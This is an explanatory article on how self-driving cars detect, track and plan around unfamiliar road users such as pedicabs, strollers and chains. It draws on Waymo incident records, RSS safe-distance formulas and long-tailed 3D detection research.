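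Lidar that directly measures how fast each point is approaching or receding can improve forecasts. *PriorMotion* (2025) reports that adding these speeds to an existing forecaster cut its average error from 1.07 to 0.89 metres for fast-moving objects and from 0.50 to 0.43 metres for slow ones. The improvement would be smaller for a pedicab crossing the vehicle's path, because little of its motion is towards or away from the sensor.

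### How many unfamiliar objects the detectors find

It is hard to compare these methods because each study counts something different.

| Study | Objects | Where | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Rare, such as horses and forklifts | In a square 160 m across | 66.5% of objects | Not measured |
| Najibi and colleagues, motion labels | Anything faster than 1 m/s | Recorded Waymo drives | 50% of objects | 31% of boxes |
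| Yan and colleagues, best method | Unfamiliar and mostly stationary | On or beside real streets | 95% of lidar points, set in advance | 32.66% of ordinary points |

The 32.66% figure from the 2026 street tests may understate the problem because Yan and colleagues did not score permanent roadside fixtures, such as benches and bus shelters. A detector could therefore flag every bench without adding to its false alarms. However, their tests included night, rain and snow, which most earlier datasets of this kind lack.

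Camera-based detectors also miss many unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Known Objects* tested detectors on general photographs, and its own method scored highest, finding 39.2% of the unfamiliar objects in one collection and 18.1% in another. Photographs of kitchens and sports fields are a poor guide to driving, but the results show that finding unfamiliar objects is difficult even in a clear picture.

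Many of the lidar tests also stop at 50 metres. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces LIDO, a specialised detector that Yan and colleagues included in their comparison. The paper tests LIDO on real lidar scans with computer models of furniture and other objects inserted within 50 metres of the sensor. Nekrasov and colleagues placed real objects on the road and annotated them up to 150 metres away, but scored detectors only up to 50 metres because labels in their main training set ended there.

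A car that detects an object 50 metres ahead has enough room to stop on a city street. At 65 mph, it would need to brake at about 8.4 m/s² even if it reacted instantly, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. A half-second delay would raise the required braking to about 12 m/s², well beyond that limit.

### Stationary, thin, low and merged objects

The motion method cannot detect a stationary object, so it misses a pedicab waiting at the kerb until the pedicab pulls out and exceeds 1 metre per second. It also misses the many vulnerable road users who move more slowly than that, such as someone edging a wheelchair off a kerb. The vehicle has to detect stationary and slow-moving road users by their shape or the space they occupy instead.

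Shape is harder to use at a distance because the number of lidar points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. An object that returns 50 points at 20 metres returns about eight at 50 metres and two at 100. Most of the objects in the tests by Nekrasov and colleagues returned fewer than 50 points on average and were less than a metre high. The researchers scored only objects with more than five points, which excluded the hardest ones. Even so, the detectors tended to classify the unexpected objects as familiar things with high confidence.

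Many methods, including that of Najibi and colleagues, remove the points near the road surface before detection begins, which may remove low objects too. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that this step misses many smaller objects. A fallen cyclist is both low and motionless, so methods that detected the cyclist a moment earlier could fail when the danger is greatest.

Lidar can miss thin objects that lie between its laser beams. If a lidar's beams are a third of a degree apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a level chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them without returning any points. A sagging chain crosses several beams but returns only a few scattered points, which software could easily discard as noise. Cameras may still detect the chain, but only if the system has been trained to treat a thin line across the road as an obstacle.

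Detection systems tend to merge objects that touch and move together. The stroller in the Waymo study shared a box with the person pushing it because they were close together and moving at nearly the same speed. Merging does little harm while the car only has to avoid the pair, but it matters more when merged objects separate, as when passengers step off a pedicab, because the system then has to split one track into several.

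### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

A vehicle that could avoid anything in the space ahead wouldn't need a class for gates to avoid hitting them. A federal investigation of Waymo (PE24016) gives some evidence on this. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the investigation on 13 May 2024, lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles in some incidents, and entered construction zones or drove in the opposing lane in others.

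A month later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) stated that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A chain that is clearly visible to a person may return very few lidar points, but this is a weaker explanation for collisions with a gate or a parked car.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo attributes them either to how its system detected the barrier or to how it responded, and reports no underlying cause, so outsiders can't tell how many of the cars missed the barrier and how many detected it but kept going.

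NHTSA asked how Waymo handles gated properties, and what happens when someone moves a barrier after the company has mapped the area. A gate that was open during mapping could be closed when a robotaxi arrives, and a system that relied too heavily on its map might treat the road as clear. NHTSA also asked how Waymo's software treats normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as something on a trailer. A detector based on motion should handle that case well, because it doesn't depend on the object staying still.

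Waymo says it had already identified barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began. It started releasing the final version on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every affected car by 26 December, two years after the first collision. The same process took about a month for the towed pickup. Waymo says the new software made these collisions significantly less likely but gives no figures. The collision on 11 December happened during the rollout, and the report doesn't specify which version the car was using.

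These 16 collisions show that a robotaxi won't always avoid a solid object in its path. They don't show how often it fails, because the recall report doesn't give the number of gates and chains the cars stopped for. They are also an imperfect test of how the cars handle objects they have no class for. Gates are common, and Waymo may well have had a class for them, in which case recognising them wasn't enough to prevent the collisions.

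NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls, as Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025) reports. By then the regulator had gathered 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals cover every behaviour under investigation, so they can't be used to estimate how often the cars hit barriers.

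Some hazards have no solid shape to detect. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Standing water is flat and barely moves, so a system that looks for raised or moving objects could easily treat it as road.

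## Choosing speed and distance around an object that cannot be named

Once a vehicle has detected an unfamiliar object, its planner has rough estimates of the object's position, size and speed. It still has to decide how closely to follow and whether to pass, and a forecast learned from other classes of object is a poor basis for either decision. Some researchers propose calculating the limits of how the object could move instead of forecasting how it will move. If the vehicle's path is safe for every movement within those limits, the planner doesn't need to identify the object.

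### Every place the object could reach

The calculation starts with the object's measured position and velocity, and a limit, *a*, on how hard it can accelerate in any direction, including braking and swerving. After *t* seconds, the object can be at most ½*at*² from where it would have been at constant velocity. Every position it could reach therefore lies within a circle of that radius, which engineers call the reachable set. The planner enlarges the circle to allow for the object's size and keeps the vehicle out of that area at that moment.

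With a limit of 2 m/s², which is generous for a pedicab, the radius is 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. The limit for a car is much higher. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) assumes an unknown driver can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² forwards, backwards or to either side, based on what a car can physically do. At that rate, the area extends 4.5 metres to each side after one second and 40.5 metres after three, which is far enough to include the buildings on most streets.

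Researchers shrink these areas by assuming that other road users obey traffic rules. The same paper gives the example of a car approaching a no-passing sign. Deleting the forbidden part of the road from the finished reachable set still leaves positions that the car could not reach without driving illegally. The paper's method keeps only the positions that the car can reach by driving legally throughout.

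A planner's safety guarantee depends on the assumptions built into it. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a planner that uses reachable sets and guarantees collision avoidance only if other road users behave consistently with its assumed traffic rules and motion models. Those assumptions are hard to choose for an unfamiliar object such as a mobility scooter, which may use the sidewalk for one block and the road for the next.

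A planner can also narrow the limits by observing the object. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) replaces the full range of actions open to a nearby car with a smaller range, so that the self-driving vehicle merges less timidly. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates an obstacle's likely actions only from its motion so far. It needs no training data, so it suits an object without a class. But ten seconds of a pedicab going straight don't show how sharply it can turn, and limits based on that motion could leave out a swerve.

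Reachable sets can also cover road users that the sensors can't detect. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats each hidden area as if it contained an obstacle with a range of possible positions and speeds. Its planner avoided every collision at three simulated intersections. The paper leaves comfort and efficiency largely for later work.

### A following distance for the worst case

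Following another road user is the easiest case, because the main danger is that it suddenly brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a rule for this as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules they developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

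- d is the gap between the follower's front and the rear of the object ahead (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- v is the follower's speed and u is the speed of the object ahead.
- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the most the follower might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking the follower will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking expected from the object ahead.

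The first two terms give the distance the follower travels before it brakes, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the object ahead. Only u and B describe that object, and the vehicle can measure u, so the object's class affects the gap only through B.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 12 metres per second and takes 0.5 seconds to respond. It might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and it then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers up to 6.25 metres before braking and 21.1 metres while braking, or 27.4 metres in all. If the object ahead is also travelling at 12 metres per second and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 9 metres to stop, so the required gap is 18.4 metres.

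If the robotaxi has no idea how hard the object can brake, it can assume that the object could stop instantly. The last term is then zero and the required gap is the full 27.4 metres. Not knowing the braking limit costs 9 metres at this speed, but much less behind a slow object:

| Robotaxi's speed | Object's speed | Gap if the object brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Gap if it could stop instantly | Extra gap |
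|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 4.4 m | 5.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 4 m/s | 26.4 m | 27.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 18.4 m | 27.4 m | 9.0 m |
| 29 m/s (65 mph) | 29 m/s | 74.7 m | 127.3 m | 52.6 m |

This helps with pedicabs, carriages and mobility scooters, most of which are slow. The rule also tolerates misclassification. If the robotaxi mistakes a pedicab for a car and assumes a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², its gap is at most 1 metre too short, even if the pedicab hits something and stops instantly.

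Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that every car could stop instantly, because traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to help set reasonable limits. A planner could reserve that assumption for objects it can't classify, which would be practical on a city street. On a freeway, the extra 53 metres would tempt other drivers to cut in.

A vehicle using the rule doesn't have to brake until the gap becomes too small. The vehicle must then start braking within the response time, and brake at b or harder until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts with a safe gap and responds this way will never hit the object ahead if the object doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion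 along the lane.

The rule would have helped in the invented pedicab example, where a robotaxi travelling at 12 metres per second is 30 metres behind a pedicab travelling at 4. The gap falls below the required 26.4 metres after about half a second, so the robotaxi would be braking within a second, even if its forecaster still predicted that the pedicab would speed up. In the invented bus example, both vehicles are travelling at 8 metres per second and are 10 metres apart, less than the 10.4 metres the rule requires. The robotaxi would have begun to drop back before the bus slowed, whatever it had inferred about the hidden front section.

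RSS also has a fallback for when another road user breaks the assumptions. The vehicle must then brake harder or steer away if this can prevent a collision without causing another. It plans the manoeuvre as if the other road user will keep speeding up or slowing down at its current rate, so the plan doesn't depend on the road user's class.

### Why sideways motion is harder to bound

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), two road users are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it. A vehicle passing a pedicab is always too close along the road while the two are side by side, so its safety depends on the sideways gap.

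Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that gap in much the same way. Each road user might accelerate towards the other during the response time and would then check its sideways movement. The object's share of the gap is:

wρ + ½sρ² + (w + sρ)² / (2c)

Here w is the object's current sideways speed towards the vehicle, s is the rate at which it might accelerate in that direction, and c is the rate at which it then slows its sideways movement. The planner adds a small margin and a similar allowance for its own vehicle.

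With a response time of 0.5 seconds, and with both the object's sideways acceleration during that time (s) and its sideways deceleration afterwards (c) at 2 m/s², an object that isn't moving sideways needs 0.5 metres of side clearance. One already drifting towards the vehicle at 1 metre per second needs 1.75 metres, or 4.75 metres if it slows its drift at only 0.5 m/s².

Not knowing an object's limits is therefore a bigger problem when the object is beside the vehicle than when it is ahead. A road user ahead can normally do nothing worse than stop dead, which adds a fixed distance to the required gap. One at the side might keep drifting toward the vehicle, and the required gap grows without limit as c approaches zero. The planner has to assume that the object will stop drifting at some point, and it can usually estimate when only from the object's class.

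Where there are no lanes, RSS uses different assumptions for different road users. Vehicles are assumed to follow curves that change gradually, and pedestrians to turn a little and then continue in a straight line. A pedestrian standing still could set off in any direction. A unicyclist can turn almost on the spot but moves much faster than someone walking, so neither set of assumptions fits well.

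The planner also needs assumptions about who will give way. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car on a road with a sidewalk doesn't have to allow for a pedestrian suddenly running out. But if someone enters the road while the car can still stop, the car must let them cross, even without a crosswalk. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg entered the left through lane when Uber's SUV was more than 75 metres away. An SUV at 44 mph needs about 64 metres to stop with the response time and braking used above, so this rule would have required it to brake for her.

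If a pedestrian without priority steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible for the collision under RSS. RSS is meant to ensure that a self-driving vehicle never causes a crash, because the only way to guarantee that it is never in one would be to keep it off the road. A robotaxi can therefore follow RSS perfectly and still hit someone whose behaviour it didn't allow for.

### When caution leaves no way past

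Wide limits on how an object might move soon make overtaking unworkable. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 12 m/s is about to pass a pedicab travelling at 4 m/s. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², it will close another 8 metres on the pedicab before matching its speed. It therefore has to commit to passing about a second before it draws level, and then needs nearly another second to get past. In those two seconds, a pedicab that could accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could move 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.

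A planner that allowed for every position the pedicab could reach would have to stay behind it unless the road was very wide. RSS would require a gap of only 50 centimetres for the pedicab, plus the robotaxi's own allowance. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that the pedicab will begin slowing its sideways movement after half a second. Human drivers assume something similar whenever they overtake a bicycle. Passing more slowly would make a collision less severe, but it would also give the pedicab more time to swerve.

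Planning software can get stuck even with modest margins. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The researchers wrote a program that placed ordinary objects around a simulated vehicle and searched for arrangements that made it give up a reasonable manoeuvre. They excluded objects directly in the vehicle's path, since stopping for those is correct.

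The program found nine flaws. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In some simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road stopped the vehicle permanently.

One of the flaws came from a fixed safety margin in Apollo. Its planner adds 40 centimetres to the near side of each stationary object and then checks whether the space left in the lane is at least 2.11 metres, the width of the car. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide and a box sits 10 centimetres outside each edge, each margin extends 30 centimetres into the lane. That leaves 2.1 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked, even though the car could drive between the boxes with 39 centimetres to spare on each side.

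These are planning faults. The boxes and bicycles were familiar objects in known positions, so the study is evidence about caution in general. But giving unfamiliar objects a larger fixed margin would make such faults more common. With a margin of 1 metre, the same car would not drive between two objects less than 4.11 metres apart. A planner could avoid this by using a smaller margin at walking pace, when the car can stop almost immediately.

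### Unnecessary stops on public roads

Companies have good reason to prefer a needless stop to a collision, and Wan and colleagues point out that one fatal crash can do a company lasting damage. But a stopped vehicle can also cause crashes. Public records give some indication of how often this happens, although they rarely identify what the vehicle was reacting to.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews crash reports Waymo filed with NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. It covers 78 crashes of driverless cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

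| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped. According to the review, Waymo's own mistakes were almost always overly cautious ones, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

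One crash began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car wasn't approved for freeways. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where the road had no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in the next two minutes and 18 seconds. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the neighbouring lane, and the pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

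The review doesn't attribute any of the 78 crashes to an unfamiliar class of road user. The freeway stop happened because the car had left the roads it was approved for. In two other cases, a Waymo may have braked for nothing. In one of these, it had apparently detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The reports come from Waymo and seldom show whether braking was necessary, so the review could have missed some needless stops among the rear-end crashes.

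The same caution has probably prevented many crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also finds that they crash less often. The institute's researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and discarded about a quarter of them, including cases where the automation was off.

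Some test drivers have been injured when self-driving cars braked for objects that weren't there. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason.

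SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their vehicles were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says the vehicles were often braking for debris that wasn't there.

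These injuries show that a planner that brakes hard for every false alarm can hurt the people inside the vehicle. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was meant to avoid such braking. But the published accounts don't identify the detector at fault or give the distance driven, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them. OSHA's narrow reporting rules also leave some injuries out. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that test drivers work in vehicles that aren't yet ready to operate without them, so passengers in the public service may face less of this risk.

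### Asking a person for help

When a robotaxi is stuck behind something it can't interpret, it can request help from a remote assistant, an employee who views the scene from an operations centre and advises the vehicle. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis rely heavily on these assistants in rare situations. He thinks there are too many kinds of rare event for companies to train on them all, and that companies have tacitly admitted this by using people to handle the rest. In his view, a robotaxi service combines a computer with human drivers, and its safety depends on four conditions.

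The vehicle has to detect when it needs help. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations, and the detectors that Nekrasov and colleagues tested often were. A timer could trigger a call for help after the vehicle has been stuck for 20 seconds, even if the vehicle hasn't recognised what is in front of it. But a timer wouldn't help a robotaxi that has mistaken a pedicab for an accelerating car and is still driving towards it.

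The assistant may also need to replay what happened before the call to understand the situation. A live camera view might not show whether a person lying on the road was hit or only tripped, or whether anything is under the tyres. In one of the crashes in Understanding AI's review, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car stopped with a wheel on his foot. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it. Moving would have been right in that case, but when the Cruise robotaxi moved, it dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath.

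An assistant must respond in time and have enough control to act on what they learn. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex situation could take tens of seconds or longer. A robotaxi at 12 metres per second travels 240 metres in 20 seconds, and the one in the pedicab example would hit the pedicab in less than four seconds. An assistant therefore can't replace a safe following distance. The vehicle has to slow down or stop by itself, somewhere it can safely wait, before the assistant tells it whether to pass. The car near the Golden Gate Bridge had more than two minutes before the crash, but it was waiting in a freeway lane.

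Koopman's last condition is that assistants' mistakes must be rare enough, because the vehicle often can't catch them. If an assistant wrongly answers that a traffic light isn't red, the vehicle may drive into the intersection. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck beside traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It requested remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come, delaying the trip by more than ten minutes. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspect a planning fault, though Waymo published no explanation.

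Unfamiliar objects alone wouldn't require many assistants on an average day. If Waymo's fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day and needs help with one such object every 5,000 miles, it makes about 110 calls a day, which one person could answer in less than two hours at a minute each. But calls come in clusters, for instance when a festival fills a district with pedicabs. Koopman urges companies to plan for surges, such as during a power outage. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. If 100 cars called ten assistants at once and each call took a minute, the last cars would wait nine minutes.

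According to Koopman, chief executives in the industry reply that remote assistants only give optional advice, as if the car were phoning a friend. He rejects this because the cars rely on that advice in situations they can't handle safely alone. One could test the claim by seeing what a robotaxi does when nobody answers. The advice is optional if the car carries on safely, but if it waits in a lane until someone comes, the assistants help keep the street safe.

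The companies' public replies about individual incidents don't answer the question. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote that their Waymo had reached the edge of its service area and braked abruptly across a highway on-ramp. Several cars swerved around it during the 45 minutes before it was towed. Waymo told the *Miami New Times* that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence" and that it learns quickly from such cases, according to Understanding AI. Waymo didn't say in the quoted reply whether an assistant had tried to move the car or had the authority to.

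## Teaching a detector rare classes: the long-tailed 3D detection experiments

A vehicle can keep a safe distance from an object it can't classify. But deciding whether to pass the object or wait behind it requires a longer forecast of its motion, which usually depends on its class. The obvious remedy is to add the missing class to the label set and train the detector to recognise it. Researchers have tested how well this works when a class has very few labelled examples, a problem they call long-tailed 3D detection.

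### How the usual scores hid rare classes

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), Peri, Dave and colleagues tested detectors on 18 classes from nuScenes instead of the usual ten. The standard test ignores strollers and debris, and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one "pedestrian" class. Most of these pedestrians are adults, so a detector can miss nearly every child and still score well. For example, if 97 of every 100 labelled pedestrians were adults and three were children (invented figures), a detector that found every adult but no children would find 97% of pedestrians.

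The researchers sorted the 18 classes by how many annotations each has:

| Group | Annotations per class | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Common | More than 50,000 | Car, truck, adult, traffic cone, barrier |
| Medium | 5,000 to 50,000 | Bicycle, motorcycle, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, construction worker, things people push or pull |
| Rare | Fewer than 5,000 | Child, stroller, police officer, emergency vehicle, personal mobility device, debris |

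The most common class has 1,670 times as many annotations as the rarest. To illustrate, if the most common class had 500,000, the rarest would have about 300. At 40 annotations per encounter, as in the earlier pedicab example, those 300 could come from seven or eight encounters.

Peri and colleagues calculated average precision (AP) for each class and then averaged the classes, so strollers count as much as cars. To calculate AP, they ranked a detector's detections of a class from most to least confident. A detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object of that class. Including lower-ranked detections adds more of the real objects but usually also more incorrect detections. AP is the area under the curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of real objects found. The researchers calculated it with position errors of up to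 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres allowed, then averaged the four results.

### Training one detector on every class

CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, groups classes of similar size and shape, such as pedestrians and traffic cones, and gives each group its own final layers. When Peri and colleagues extended this design to 18 classes, the detector scored 0.1 out of 100 for both strollers and children.

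Grouping classes by hand doesn't suit a class as varied as debris. Giving each class its own stack of layers doesn't work either, because the network can memorise the few strollers in its training data instead of learning what strollers have in common.

Grouping also made the detector delete correct detections. Detectors often draw several overlapping boxes around one object, then keep the highest-scoring box and delete the others. CenterPoint did this across all the classes in a group. If it drew two overlapping boxes around a child, one labelled "child" with a score of 0.3 and one labelled "adult" with a score of 0.5 (invented figures), it deleted the "child" box. Rare classes tend to get lower scores, so their boxes were usually the ones deleted.

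The researchers replaced the groups with one shared network that has a single simple layer for each class, and they deleted overlapping boxes only within the same class. The average score over all classes rose from 31.2 to 39.2, the stroller score rose to 4.3, and the car score rose from 82.4 to 88.1. Adding a class takes only one more layer, but the network still needs labelled examples for training.

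### Sharing features through a hierarchy

Peri and colleagues then trained the detector to give each object three labels from a hierarchy. For example, a child is labeled "child", "pedestrian" and "object". The detector makes 22 maps of its surroundings: one for each of the 18 classes, three for the broader groups (vehicle, pedestrian and movable object), and one for objects of any kind. It scores each label separately, so a high score for "pedestrian" doesn't force down the score for "child", as it would if the scores had to sum to one.

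The network learns the "pedestrian" label from a huge number of adults and can use the same features to recognise rarer kinds of pedestrian. After training, the detector reports only the specific classes. A pedicab class could share features with bicycles in the same way, since nuScenes counts bicycles as vehicles.

The hierarchy raised the stroller score to 8.7 and the overall average to 40.4, but the child score stayed at 0.1. Its effect on rare classes also varied between detectors. In PointPillars, another lidar detector, it raised the overall average from 30.0 to 31.2 but lowered the rare-class average from 3.4 to 2.9.

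Another common remedy is to show the network rare objects more often, for instance by pasting copies of them into other scenes. Rare objects then appear more often in training than on the road, so the network raises more false alarms. The researchers tried to limit this by stopping the extra copies for the last five of 20 passes through the training data. The average for rare classes rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but the average for common classes fell from 77.1 to 73.8.

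### Checking lidar detections against a camera

Lidar returns so few points from a small object, such as a stroller, that even people struggle to recognise it from the points. A lidar detector therefore often finds the object and measures its position well but assigns it the wrong class. Camera images show clearly what an object is but give a poor estimate of its distance.

Peri and colleagues used a camera detector called FCOS3D to filter the lidar detections, keeping only those within a set distance of a camera detection. This raised the stroller score from 8.7 to 31.6, the largest gain of any step. FCOS3D on its own averaged 20.9 over all classes, about half the lidar detector's 40.4, but it could still improve the lidar results because the two detectors made different mistakes.

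| Version of CenterPoint | Stroller AP | Child AP | Average of all 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of classes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31.2 |
| One shared set of final layers | 4.3 | 0.1 | 39.2 |
| Hierarchy added | 8.7 | 0.1 | 40.4 |
| Camera filter added | 31.6 | 5.3 | 43.6 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 5 points, apparently measured from the version with shared final layers, which gained 4.4 points. The stroller score of 0.1 comes from the version with separate groups, whose overall average rose by 12.4 points.

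### Partial credit for a near miss

Mistaking a child for an adult is much less dangerous than failing to detect the child, so Peri and colleagues devised a more lenient score based on the hierarchy. Normally, reporting an adult where there is a child counts as a false alarm. The lenient score ignores such a report if the two classes are in the same broad group. An even more lenient version ignores confusion between any two classes.

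With the camera filter, the child score rose from 5.3 to 15.2 when the researchers stopped penalizing confusion between classes in the same group, and only to 16.9 when they stopped penalizing confusion between any classes. For construction workers, the scores were 35.8, 52.0 and 56.3. Most of the mistakes they stopped penalizing were therefore between similar classes.

However, the score gives less credit than its name suggests. If the detector labels a child as an adult, the lenient score for adults no longer counts a false alarm, but the score for children still counts a missed child. The score for children therefore can't show how many of the missed children the detector found but labeled as adults.

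Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*. When they ignored class differences within a group, the lidar detector CenterPoint found 95.5% of pedestrians, 90.7% of movable objects and 85.5% of vehicles. This suggests that it finds most objects but has more trouble classifying them. But adults make up most of the pedestrian group, so the 95.5% could hide many missed children, just as the standard test does.

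### What a stroller score of 31.6 means on the road

AP reflects both missed objects and false alarms, so an AP of 31.6 doesn't mean that the detector finds 31.6% of strollers. A detector could get roughly this score by finding about a third of the strollers with no false alarms, or by finding all of them but raising two false alarms for each real stroller. A vehicle using the first detector would miss most strollers, while one using the second would often slow down for strollers that didn't exist.

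Detectors lose some points for errors in position. A detection 1.5 metres from a stroller's centre counts as correct in only two of the four calculations, though the error might not matter if the car leaves a wide gap.

A vehicle also gets many chances to detect a stroller as it approaches, but the misses aren't independent, because whatever hides a stroller in one frame will probably hide it in the next. If they were independent, a one-in-three chance of detection on each attempt would give an 87% chance of detecting the stroller at least once in five attempts.

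The vehicle may also detect the stroller but classify it as something else, or detect the adult pushing it. Peri and colleagues acknowledge the argument that detecting the adult is enough, but point out that a stroller can be left unattended. A score of 31.6 is a large improvement on 0.1, but a vehicle with this detector would still need another way to avoid the strollers it doesn't recognise.

### Combining two separately trained detectors

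Filtering can remove a wrong lidar detection but can't correct its class. Ma and colleagues developed a method that can correct the class. It is called late fusion because it combines the finished results of a lidar detector and a camera detector. Their camera detector draws flat rectangles on the image and doesn't estimate distance.

The system projects each 3D lidar box onto the camera image and compares the resulting rectangle with those from the camera detector. It measures the overlap between two rectangles by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, if both are 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 2,400 pixels and cover 4,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If the overlap is above a set threshold, the system treats the two detections as the same object.

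What it does next depends on which detectors reported the object:

- If only the camera detector reported it, the system discards the detection.
- If only the lidar detector reported it, the system keeps the detection but multiplies its score by 0.4.
- If both reported it but disagree about its class, the system uses the camera's class and score with the lidar's 3D box.
- If both reported the same class, the system combines their scores.

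Matching on the image avoids errors in estimated distance. The rare-class average was 9.3 when the researchers used lidar points to turn the camera rectangles into 3D boxes and matched them in 3D, and 29.2 when they matched on the image.

#### Combining the scores

A lidar score of 0.5 may not mean the same as a camera score of 0.5, since lidar detectors tend to be underconfident. The researchers adjust each detector's raw scores with a number τ, which they choose separately for each class:

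adjusted score = sigmoid(raw score / τ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88 if τ is 1 and 0.73 if τ is 2. The system then combines the two adjusted scores:

combined score ∝ (camera score × lidar score) / prior

The prior is the probability of the class before either sensor detects anything. Both scores already include it, so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by the prior corrects this. For example, a hypothetical camera score of 0.6, lidar score of 0.5 and prior of 0.4 give 0.75, which is higher than either score.

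The formula assumes that, for a given class, the two detectors' scores are independent. This is only roughly true, since a distant or half-hidden stroller is hard for both to detect, but Ma and colleagues accept that the assumption need not hold exactly. They choose the values of τ and the prior that give the best AP on validation data, so the prior needn't match the class's actual frequency. They report their main results on nuScenes' official validation recordings. If they also tuned on those recordings, the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

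#### Using more images for training

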